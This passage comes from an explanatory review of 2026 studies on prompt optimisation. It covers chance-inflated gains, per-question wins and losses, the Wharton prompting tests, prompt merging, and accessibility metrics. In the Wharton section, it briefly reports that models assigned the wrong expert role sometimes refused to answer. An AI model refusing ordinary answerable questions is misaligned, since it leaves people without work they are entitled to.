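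So questions that favour different prompts could be the cause, and the AIME measurements are consistent with this. With $M$ fixed, the signal weakened as *p1* added questions, which by the formula requires a negative $C$. On IFBench the signal stayed constant. *p1* takes this to mean that a prompt that helps one IFBench question usually helps the rest, but by the formula, strong agreement would have made the signal grow. IFBench's advantage may instead be that its scores depend far more on the prompt, which makes $V$ large.

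But the winning prompt, which told the model to write down its thoughts unedited, including dead ends and doubts, raised accuracy on all four later contests that *p1* tested, by 7.0 points on AIME 2025, 7.9 on AIME 2026, and 4.7 and 1.5 on two rounds of a Harvard–MIT contest. It does not seem to help some questions at the expense of others. The search on 30 questions therefore missed a prompt that was better on average, and a noisy signal explains this at least as well as a real conflict between questions. *p1* does not count which questions each prompt won or lost, which would test this directly.

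The size of the gain also depends on which questions are kept. *p1* picked subsets whose scores differed most between prompts, after subtracting the variation it estimated was due to chance. With Qwen3 4B, it tried five subsets of one to four questions, which led to scores between 45.0% and 54.0% on AIME 2025, with an average of 49.0%. Training on a single question raised the training score but brought little or no improvement on other questions. With the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the best subset gained 1.4 points, and GEPA gained nothing when it used the two winning questions for training or for selection.

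On IFBench, training on smaller subsets of questions raised accuracy less. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.5% with all 64 questions, to 37.4% with 16, and to 35.4% with one, even though the gain on the training questions was largest with one.

Singhal and colleagues used a milder version of the same idea. They dropped training questions that the model answered correctly no more often with a good prompt than with a bad one, and left the selection and held-out questions untouched. This removed up to half of the training data for some benchmarks. Many training questions remain, so there is less risk of fitting the prompt to one or two of them.

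## Gains that chance explains: 72 optimisation runs and a pool of 36 prompts

Some searches in the last section returned a prompt that scored lower than their starting prompt. Two studies from 2026 help show how common this is, and how large a gain can appear when no prompt is actually better.

### Half of the runs scored below a plain prompt

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six optimisers three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 72 runs. In 49% of the runs, the optimised prompt scored lower than a zero-shot prompt, which is a plain instruction without worked examples.

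The six methods included APE and several evolutionary searches, which generate new prompts from old ones. Zhang and colleagues designed one of these searches, PROSE, to favour reliable prompts. PROSE based 30% of each candidate's rating on how consistent its scores were and how rarely it failed badly, but the resulting prompts were no more robust than those from simpler methods.

The 49% is an average over tasks with different results. On HelpSteer2, a dataset for training models that score replies, all six optimisers beat the plain prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If all 18 runs on that task beat it, then 35 of the other 54 runs, or 65%, scored below it. The 72 runs are also not independent, because every run on a task is compared with the same plain prompt. If that prompt scored well by luck on the test questions, all six optimisers would look worse on that task.

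Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Amazon's Nova Lite and found a higher failure rate. Of the 24 pairings of method and task, seven averaged above the plain prompt, 14 below it and three level with it. The average change was a loss of about 0.35 points. But reporting only the best method on each task would show an average gain of 1.25 points from the same results.

### When a task has room to improve

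According to Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 was the exception because it rewards a form of output that Claude Haiku can produce but doesn't by default. A search can find an instruction that asks for this form, but the other tasks had no such instruction to find. With Nova Lite, five of the six methods scored below the plain prompt on HelpSteer2, so the room to improve depends on the model as well as the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise testing again after every model update.

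They also propose a ten-minute test of headroom (how far a better prompt could raise the score) to run before a full search. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for the rule behind it is weak, with only one clear success among four tasks.

*p1* ran a slower, more thorough test. It sampled 128 answers per question under each of 16 system prompts to estimate the real differences between the prompts. It then optimised a separate prompt for each of ten AIME problems, with three runs per problem. Optimisation helped more on problems where the 16 prompts differed more.

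The 72 runs by Zhang and colleagues used tasks with one model and one prompt, so they apply directly to task-level prompts, although the paper's title refers to "compound AI systems", which chain several model calls together. A separate experiment with 18,000 evaluations covered two-step systems, in which one model passes its output to another. Zhang and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each step, tested all 100 pairs, and found no significant sign that the best prompt for one step depended on the prompt used in the other. This suggests that people can improve the two prompts separately.

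That experiment can't show whether different questions need different prompts, because the analysis compares prompts by their averages over all questions and treats the rest of the variation as noise.

### How good the best of 36 equal prompts looks

Suppose 36 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and someone tests them on the same 300 questions. Each measured score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or 2.65 percentage points. The highest of the 36 scores will almost certainly be above 70%, by luck alone.

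Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much the measured gain of the best candidate overstates its true gain. When all the prompts are equally good, it reduces to

$$\text{expected overstatement} = \kappa_N \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $d$ is the share of questions that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong. $\kappa_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.12 for 36.

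If the prompts' errors are independent, one prompt is right and the other wrong on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the questions for any two prompts. The score of the best of the 36 is then overstated by 2.12 × 2.65 = 5.6 points. If all 36 prompts fail on the same 90 questions, their scores are identical and the overstatement is zero. The table gives the overstatement in points for 300 questions.

| Share of questions on which two prompts differ | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 36 |
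|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (independent errors) | 2.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 8% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Testing more prompts raises the figure slowly, and using four times as many questions halves it.

Real prompts fall between the two extremes. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), the starting and optimised prompts had different results on 6% to 35% of the test questions, depending on the benchmark and model. If 36 prompts differed from each other that much, the best one's measured accuracy on 300 questions would be 2 to 5 percentage points too high.

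### Estimating the chance baseline from real results

The formula treats every pair of prompts alike, and it applies only to scores that are simple averages. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimated the effect of luck directly from the models' answers. They tested prompts with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on three yes-or-no tasks. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and the third task asks about toxicity in six languages.

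The CivilComments pool had 36 prompts. Optimisers such as APE, GEPA and EvoPrompt produced 25 of them. The other 11 were copies of the starting prompt with a different rule for unsure cases, which made the model stricter or more lenient.

Marchenko and Somov scored each prompt by the group on which it did worst. On CivilComments, the groups are eight identities that a comment may mention, such as a religion or race. Within each group, they averaged the accuracy on toxic comments and the accuracy on harmless ones. The lowest of the eight averages is the prompt's worst-group score. A prompt's gain is its worst-group score minus the starting prompt's, even if the two prompts do worst on different groups.

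They then estimated how large the best gain would be if no prompt were better than the starting one:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some examples appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every prompt.
2. Compute each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on this new set.
3. Subtract the gain that the prompt had on the original test. This removes any real advantage and leaves only the variation due to the choice of examples.
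4. Record the largest of the resulting numbers.

The chance baseline is the average of the numbers recorded over 4,000 repetitions. The p-value is the share of those numbers that are at least as large as the observed best gain. Using the same examples for every prompt preserves the overlap in the prompts' errors, which the formula needs as an input.

The table gives gains in points. Scores over all examples nearly equal ordinary accuracy because each test has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases.

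| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Toxicity in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the pool | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Worst group: best gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Worst group: chance baseline | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Worst group: p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| All examples: best gain | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| All examples: chance baseline | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All examples: p-value | 0.53 | below 0.001 | 0.14 |

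On CivilComments, the best of the 36 prompts gained less than the average expected from chance. The prompts did change the model's answers, but mostly by trading errors on toxic comments for errors on harmless ones. No prompt significantly raised accuracy over all comments, and five lowered it. On MultiNLI, the largest worst-group gain was 2.7 times the chance baseline, and the gain over all examples was about six times.

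These tests were large, and the 0.8-point baseline for all CivilComments examples comes from 3,584 comments. On 300 comments, the same pool would have a baseline of nearly 3 points, which is larger than many of the gains that papers on prompt optimisation report.

### How a worst-group score can hide a gain

On the six-language task, Amharic was the worst group, scoring 72.1%. One of GEPA's prompts raised it to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. With the same prompt, German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the new worst group. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

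With GEPA's prompt, the model caught 85% of the toxic Amharic comments and wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless ones. With the best one-line edit, it caught 76% and wrongly flagged 30%. GEPA's advantage over that edit therefore didn't come simply from calling more comments toxic.

Averaged over the six languages, this prompt gained only about one point. Using a separate prompt for each language could keep the Amharic gain and avoid the German loss, but using one prompt for all six means accepting both.

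Worst-group scores are also noisier, because each group contains only some of the test examples. When Marchenko and Somov divided the MultiNLI examples into ten random groups, the number of optimised prompts with a significant gain fell from 17 of 22 to none, although the model's answers had not changed.

Gains that pass these tests may still hold for only one model. Four prompts significantly improved Gemma's results on the worst group. Marchenko and Somov ran the same prompts on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 235B, and none of the four gains appeared on either model. One prompt that had gained 3.2 points on MultiNLI's worst genre with Gemma lost 3.4 points on each of the other two models.

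### Gains on the selection questions

The same luck affects the scores an optimiser uses to choose a prompt. *SPLICE* (2026) reports an example on SST-5, a sentiment classification task with five categories. The prompt its search chose beat the starting prompt by 59.9% to 54.0% on the selection questions, but only by 56.3% to 56.2% on the test questions.

Hu and Tang measured this with GEPA and a small Qwen model. They repeated each search five times and scored each result on 600 held-out questions. The table shows the average gain in points when GEPA had only 16 selection questions.

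| Task | Gain on the 16 selection questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions into types) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 selection questions, the two gains differed by at most three points. The larger set gave a more accurate estimate, but it did not help GEPA find a better prompt. On TREC, the held-out gain stayed at about 19 points regardless of the size of the set.

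Hu and Tang also tested a correction that needs little compute, for simpler search loops in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instruction. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still off by about six points. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the selection questions and 5.2 on the test questions.

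### Gains too large to be luck

Luck cannot explain a 19-point gain on 600 held-out questions that appears in repeated searches. Other large gains have held up when a different researcher ran the experiment. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) ran GEPA with Qwen3 8B and found gains of 23.0 points on HotpotQA and 19.7 on HoVer, slightly more than the 20.0 and 17.0 that Agrawal and colleagues had found.

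Chen also tested how much of the gain depends on an elaborate search. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a minimal version of APE's method of proposing and scoring prompts matched GEPA's average over six benchmarks with 55% fewer evaluations, although GEPA scored six points higher on HotpotQA. Each average comes from a single run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

Many of the largest gains came from replacing a weak starting prompt. On TREC, Hu and Tang's optimisation loops began with a one-sentence instruction, and with the newer Qwen model the first rewrite produced at least 90% of the final gain. When they restarted GEPA from its own best TREC prompt with 16 selection questions, its score on those questions rose another 25.0 points, but held-out accuracy rose only 1.6 points. Someone who already has a competent prompt should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the largest ones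 reported.

### Which edits go with gains and losses

If optimisation fails for systematic reasons, an optimiser could learn to avoid the edits that cause the failures. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for such reasons in about 20,000 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA searches. For each pair, they recorded the change in accuracy and the kind of text the optimiser had added.

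Gong and Wen's main analysis used 2,095 pairs from MIPROv2, covering 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each prompt on 12 traits, such as irrelevant detail, and a program searched the added text for set phrases. The researchers then compared edits that increased a trait with edits that did not, weighting the pairs so that the two groups were similar in length, prior accuracy, model and benchmark.

They tested 75 combinations of edit and task type. Four associations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests:

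| Edit | Task type | Associated change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| More prompting to reflect on one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 |
| More irrelevant or redundant detail | Sequential | −6.0 |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" | Maths | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

Gong and Wen conclude that failures are not purely random. The loss from asking for brevity is plausible, because a model told to be brief may skip reasoning steps it needs. The other results are less secure. The maths loss came mostly from MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. The models already averaged 97% on these maths benchmarks, so their accuracy had far more room to fall than to rise.

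The result for irrelevant detail also conflicts with a simpler measure, the prompt's word count, which Gong and Wen used to check GPT-4o's ratings of such detail. On sequential tasks, longer prompts went with a gain of 9.7 points, not a loss.

The study is also observational. An optimiser tends to add reminders after a prompt has failed, and it often changes several things at once, so a reminder may be a sign of a prompt that was already doing badly, not the cause of the loss. Gong and Wen acknowledge both problems and do not claim that the edits caused the changes in score. Showing causation would require adding the same sentence to many randomly chosen prompts and scoring them on held-out questions.

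The number of questions a prompt still got wrong was also almost unrelated to how much the next edit gained (a correlation of 0.05). Low accuracy alone is therefore a poor sign that a search will help. The questions a model gets wrong may be too hard for it under any prompt, or different questions may need different prompts.

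## Why one prompt does not suit every question: the Wharton tests and counts of questions won and lost

An overall score doesn't show which questions are too hard for a model and which need different prompts. Telling them apart takes results for each question, with many answers to average out sampling noise. Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School collected 100 answers per question for each prompt.

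### Three standards for passing a question

The Wharton tests on GPQA Diamond used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. Besides the baseline prompt, the researchers tested one without its closing instruction on answer format, one that opened with "Please" and one that opened with "I order you".

The Wharton researchers collected 100 answers to each question and used three standards for a pass. The strictest requires all 100 answers to be right, for uses that can't tolerate any error. The next requires 90, roughly what people might accept from a human. The loosest requires 51, which suits someone who asks several times and takes the majority answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that passed, calculated from the reported margins over 25%.

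| Model | Prompt | All 100 right | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 30 | 36 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | No suffix | 22 | 30 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | "Please" | 24 | 31 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | "I order you" | 22 | 33 | 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Baseline | 30 | 33 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | No suffix | 17 | 23 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | "Please" | 15 | 24 | 43 |
| GPT-4o mini | "I order you" | 16 | 23 | 37 |

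The choice of standard changed the score more than the choice of prompt did. The baseline's advantage disappeared at the loosest standard, so the baseline made the models more consistent without increasing the number of questions they usually got right.

Meincke and colleagues stress that, at the strictest standard, neither model beat the 25% expected from random guessing. This comparison is too harsh, because a program that guesses among four options gets 25% of single attempts right but would almost never get the same question right 51 times out of 100, let alone every time.

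### "Please" against "I order you"

For GPT-4o, pass rates with the "Please" and "I order you" prompts differed by at most about four points at any standard, and none of these differences was significant. For GPT-4o mini, the only significant difference was at the loosest standard, where the pass rate with "Please" was about six points higher.

The differences on individual questions were much larger. GPT-4o's success rate was 61 points higher with one opening on one question, and 63 points higher with the other opening on another question. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction, and the smallest of these 20 is 22 points.

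All 20 are significant at the 1% level, but about two of the 198 questions would reach that level by chance. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, requires a p-value below 0.00025. Seventeen of the 20 meet it, seven in one direction and ten in the other. So at least 17 questions, or 9% of the set, differed by more than chance would explain. The full number may be higher, because the published list stops at 20.

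These swings had little effect on the average. A 60-point change on one of 198 questions changes overall accuracy by 0.3 points. The ten largest differences in one direction add up to 1.6 points of overall accuracy and the ten largest in the other direction to 2.0, a net difference of 0.4. Using the better opening for each of these 20 questions would raise accuracy by about 1.6 to 2.0 points over using one opening throughout, plus any gain from the smaller differences on other questions.

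The significance tests treat the 100 answers as independent, but at temperature zero, the same quirks of the software that runs the model may affect answers collected at the same time. A second batch of 100 answers to the same prompt would show how much a question's success rate drifts between batches. Meincke and colleagues report no such control. This drift is unlikely to explain a 60-point swing, but it might explain some of the smaller ones.

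### Later Wharton reports and newer models

The group's later reports found similarly small average effects, according to the summaries in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*. Asking for step-by-step reasoning modestly raised the average accuracy of models that don't reason by default, but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. Threatening a model or offering it a tip had no significant effect on difficult benchmarks. Accuracy on some questions again changed dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help which question. The fourth report tested expert roles, such as "You are a world-class physics expert", on six models and about 500 difficult questions. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that these roles gave no consistent gain, while asking the model to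 answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. When assigned the wrong kind of expertise, models sometimes refused to answer, in some cases more than 10 times in 25 attempts.

Newer models show the same pattern when researchers add irrelevant text instead of changing the wording. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. They averaged how much each question's success rate changed, whether up or down, and subtracted the change expected from chance, which they estimated by resampling the answers given without the text.

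With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. The success rate on a typical question changed by 1.4 to 4.9 points, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 4 to 12 points. Mistral Large 3 was much less stable. On GPQA, its average accuracy fell by 3.0 points, but the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 53 points.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation between two models' per-question changes averaged zero. Within one model, GPT-5.4, different kinds of irrelevant text tended to affect the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37. Accuracy changed somewhat more on questions the model was unsure about, but its uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut the average change on MMLU-Pro from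 4.3 points to 1.3, so the large changes in models that answer immediately probably overstate the effect on models that reason first.

### Recoveries, regressions and churn

Mitra and Mahmud counted the same gains and losses after prompt optimisation. A recovery is a question that the model got wrong with the old prompt and right with the new one. A regression is the reverse. If there are $R$ recoveries and $G$ regressions, then

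$$\text{net change} = R - G, \qquad \text{churn} = R + G = |R-G| + 2\min(R,G)$$

Churn is the number of questions whose result changed. A prompt that fixes two questions and breaks none has the same net change as one that fixes ten and breaks eight, but the first has a churn of 2 and the second has a churn of 18.

For two prompts, the oracle gap is the smaller of $R$ and $G$, which counts the questions that only the less accurate prompt solves.

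In their experiments, GPT-5 rewrote each prompt up to three times. From the second rewrite on, it received a list of the questions its previous edit had fixed and broken. The table compares the starting prompt with the final one on held-out questions. Hearsay is a legal test of whether an out-of-court statement is being used to prove that what it asserts is true. The last column is calculated from the counts. For MMLU, it is the sum of the gaps within six subjects, because each subject had its own prompt.

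| Benchmark | Model | Questions | Recoveries | Regressions | Net change | Churn | Oracle gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 | 10.0 |
| PUPA | GPT-4o mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +4 | 10 | 7.9 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| IFBench | GPT-4o mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 | 4.8 |
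| Hearsay | GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 | 16.3 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 | 12.2 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 | 5.6 |
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +9 | 25 | 1.8 |

In five of the nine rows, the number of changed results was at least five times the net change. On Hearsay with GPT-4o mini, 17 results changed, for a net loss of one question. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the original prompt only asked the model to decide whether the statement was hearsay. The final prompt laid out a six-step legal procedure, which raised accuracy on the selection questions from 76% to 96%. On the test questions, it corrected seven wrong answers but led the model to get six others wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

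On PUPA with GPT-4.1 Mini, however, the new prompt fixed ten questions and broke none, so keeping the old prompt for some questions would have gained nothing.

Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether the list of fixed and broken questions helped GPT-5. On Hearsay with GPT-4o mini, they repeated the last two rewrites five times with the list and five times without it. An average of 3.1 of the 25 working questions changed result per rewrite with the list, compared with 5.2 without it. But the net gain per rewrite was nearly the same, at 0.3 questions with the list and 0.2 without it, and test accuracy fell by more than five points either way.

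### How well single runs identify the changed questions

Mitra and Mahmud ran each prompt once per test question, so some of the changes in results are sampling noise. To check this on IFBench, they ran an unchanged prompt twice with GPT-4o mini, and one of 42 results changed, compared with ten after optimisation. At a rate of one in 42, noise would account for about one of the 17 changes on Hearsay. But with only 42 results, the true rate could be as high as about 13%, which would mean six changes on Hearsay. Most of the 17 are probably still real if the model is about as consistent on Hearsay as on IFBench.

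Even if the total is roughly right, single runs may misidentify which questions changed. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) kept the prompt the same and asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate differed by at least 20 points between two models and the difference was significant after correction for the number of questions. Each of the three upgrades produced both reliable gains and reliable losses on all three benchmarks. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5, for example, accuracy on IFBench fell by 3.9 points, with 13.3% of the questions reliably worse and 6.7% reliably better.

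Xu and Wu then picked one answer at random for each question and model, as if they had run each question only once. The table compares the two methods over all 2,700 question-upgrade pairs.

| Result from 50 answers | One answer: wrong to right | One answer: right to wrong | One answer: no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably better | 120 | 8 | 127 |
| Reliably worse | 10 | 87 | 105 |
| Practically the same | 25 | 26 | 1,817 |
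| Unclear | 66 | 54 | 255 |

The single answers showed 207 of the 457 reliable changes in the right direction and 18 in the wrong direction, and missed the other 232. Only about half of the 396 changes they showed matched a reliable change in the same direction. Recoveries and regressions from single runs are therefore a poor guide to which questions need a different prompt. The error rate was probably lower for Mitra and Mahmud, who set the temperature to zero. Xu and Wu could not do that, and they had chosen benchmarks on which the models were often inconsistent.

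### Merging two prompts that solve different questions

If two prompts solve different questions, combining their instructions might solve both sets. Cázares (2026), in *Less Is More*, tried this in an algebra competition. A magma is a set with one operation that combines two elements, with no further rules. Each problem gives two laws and asks whether every magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. For example, the answer is false for the laws $x*y = y*x$ and $(x*y)*z = x*(y*z)$, because an operation can satisfy the first without satisfying the second. Each competitor submitted one text of at most 10 KB, which accompanied every problem.

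Over five weeks, Cázares wrote more than 45 versions of the prompt, mainly for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. On 400 hard problems, the model scored 59.75% without added text and 79.25% with his best version. He describes a "single-prompt ceiling" of roughly 71% to 79%, beyond which further edits brought no gains that held up elsewhere.

His evidence from merging comes from 50 of these problems. One parent prompt did better on problems whose correct answer is "false", and the other on those whose answer is "true". The table gives the number solved, calculated from his percentages.

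| Prompt | "True" problems (of 24) | "False" problems (of 26) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN35 | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| AN35b | 19 | 17 | 36 |
| Merged prompt, AN38 | 17 | 20 | 37 |

The merged prompt scored close to its parents' average on each kind of problem. If it had matched the better parent on each kind, it would have solved 41 problems. Cázares reports that three later merges did no better than average, and concludes that a model given two competing strategies blends them instead of choosing the right one for each problem.

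The differences are only a few problems, though. He also found that one prompt, run twice on the same 69 problems, scored 73.9% and then 79.7%, but he did not average repeated runs. On all 400 problems, the merged prompt solved 78.5% of the "true" problems and 65.4% of the "false" ones. AN35b, one of its parents, scored almost the same on the sample of 50 (79.2% and 65.4%), so the merged prompt may just have behaved like that parent. The parents' results come only from that sample, so the averaging effect remains unconfirmed.

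The target of 41 is also misleading because a selector would have to know the answer already to use AN35 on "false" problems and AN35b on "true" ones. The two prompts may differ mainly in how readily they lead the model to say "true", and such a bias inflates the hindsight oracle's score, as guessing did for BERT. Cázares suggests choosing a prompt by the form of the equations, which a program can detect, and estimates a ceiling of 92%. That figure is the model's accuracy on easier problems, so the estimate assumes that the right choice of prompt would make hard problems equally easy.

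His best prompt also shows that gains on one kind of problem can come with smaller losses on the other. It moved a check for one special kind of "true" problem ahead of the list of counterexamples. On the same 400 problems, it solved 34 more "true" problems than AN38 and only four fewer "false" ones.

On the competition's official test, however, this prompt scored 55.5%, slightly below the 56.3% that the model scored with no added text. AN38 scored 65.3%. Cázares attributes the 24-point drop to a different mix of problems and warns that a large local gain may not carry over. But the official test may have used the same 400 problems as his local set, because the three scores match 222, 225 and 261 correct answers out of 400. He says the official test had 20 problems, which could not produce a score of 55.5%. If the problems were the same, the drop would come from how the model was run and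 would be little evidence about which prompts suit which problems.

Other entries also did well on one set of problems and badly on another. One scored 99.0% on a different hard set of 200 problems, but 56.3% on the set where the model scored the same with no added text. Cázares treats such results as a trade-off between kinds of problem. A simpler explanation is that the added text contained answers to the 200 public problems and did not help with others. Of the 13 entries with scores on both sets, only one exceeded 65% on each, scoring 83.0% and 70.8%. Its title, "bank_lookup_v8", suggests that it may also have relied on stored answers.

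## Accessibility profiles (2026): success on each question across equivalent wordings

A reworded question has no column in the question-by-prompt table because its wording fits only that question. Researchers can still count how many wordings of each question a model answers correctly. Faghih and colleagues based their October 2026 study on this count. Two years earlier, another group had scored the best and worst wording of each request.

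### The best and worst wording of each request

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the kind of requests people send to chatbots, such as suggesting keywords for an advert or judging whether an email is spam. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Most of the requests have no answer key, so GPT-4 Turbo compared each reply with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's reply was better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means the model did as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

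Llama 2 70B Chat had a win rate of 32.2% on the original requests and 29.2% averaged over all eleven wordings. Its win rate was 54.9% with the best wording of each request and 9.4% with the worst, a gap of 45 points. Some single requests varied far more. A smaller Llama 2 model classified an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" as probably spam under the original wording and probably not spam under a paraphrase, and its estimated chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo fell from 99% to 0.05%.

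Cao and colleagues got the 45-point gap by picking the best and worst wordings separately for each request and then averaging, not by comparing two fixed prompts. Sadrieh lists the result among dataset-level comparisons of the best and worst template, but no single prompt scored 9.4%. A user would get that score only by using the worst of eleven wordings every time.

The gap also depends on how many wordings there are to choose from. Cao and colleagues recalculated it for every possible subset of the eleven:

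| Wordings per request | Worst (%) | Best (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 | 33.6 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 54.1 | 44.2 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 45.5 |

Two people who phrase the same request differently can therefore expect results about 16 points apart, which is a more useful figure than 45. Some of the 16-point gap may be chance, because two replies to an identical prompt can also differ in quality, and Cao and colleagues reported no error bars.

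The researchers could not find a way to identify the worst wording beforehand. The ranking of wordings by performance differed widely across the seven models they tested, with a Kendall's W of 0.24. How predictable a model found a prompt's text was a poor guide to how well it would do, and a small network trained on Llama 2's hidden states did barely better than chance. When the researchers showed a model two wordings and asked which would help it reply better, it picked the right one 50% to 53% of the time. Even when the pair was the best and the worst wording, the highest success rate was 59%.

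Averaging the model's next-word probabilities over all the wordings gave Llama 2 70B Chat a win rate of 31.4%, whichever wording the user started from. This protects users from a bad wording but does no better than the original requests. For the 13-billion-parameter version, averaging scored 6.7 points lower than a typical wording.

### Accessibility, Access@k and Reliable@k

Faghih and colleagues define the accessibility of question $q$, written $A_q$, as the probability that a model answers correctly when given a wording drawn at random from those with the same meaning. If the model succeeds on $c$ of the $m$ wordings tested, the estimate is $c/m$. Unlike a best and a worst score, this estimate shows whether the model fails on one wording in ten or nine in ten.

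They call a question reliable for a model if the estimate is 1, absent if it is 0, and brittle if it lies in between. The accessibility profile is the distribution of $A_q$ over all questions in a benchmark.

Two summaries of the profile describe what happens over $k$ attempts, each with a different wording. Access@$k$ is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and Reliable@$k$ is the chance that all of them do:

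$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\big[1-(1-A_q)^k\big], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\big[A_q^k\big]$$

Access@$k$ suits tasks where someone can check each answer and retry until one is correct, such as writing code with a test suite, while Reliable@$k$ suits tasks where mistakes will go unnoticed.

Putting $c/m$ straight into these formulas gives biased results, because $c/m$ is itself a noisy estimate and raising it to a power distorts the noise. Faghih and colleagues instead count the ways of choosing $k$ of the $m$ tested wordings. For one question, the estimates are

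$$\text{Access@}k: \; 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{Reliable@}k: \; \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

Suppose a model succeeds on 6 of 10 wordings. There are 252 ways to choose five wordings from ten, and the model succeeds on all five in only 6 of them, so Reliable@5 is 6/252, or 2.4%. Only four wordings fail, so any choice of five includes at least one success, and Access@5 is 100%. Putting 0.6 into the first pair of formulas would give 7.8% and 99.0% instead.

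| Attempts, each with a different wording | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.4% |

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the name "reliable@k" for a measure that gives a model credit for a task only if it passes all $k$ of a fixed set of related prompts. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original tasks in IFEval but only about 78% when it had to pass ten versions of each, a relative drop of 18.3%. Not all of the versions were equivalent, because some added a further requirement and others changed the target, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. An older measure, pass^k, runs one identical prompt $k$ times, so it captures sampling noise but not the effect of wording.

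### Which models looked better

Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different profiles. Suppose one model solves half the questions under every wording, while another solves every question under half of its wordings. Both average 50%, but the first scores 50% on both Access@5 and Reliable@5, while the second scores 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5.

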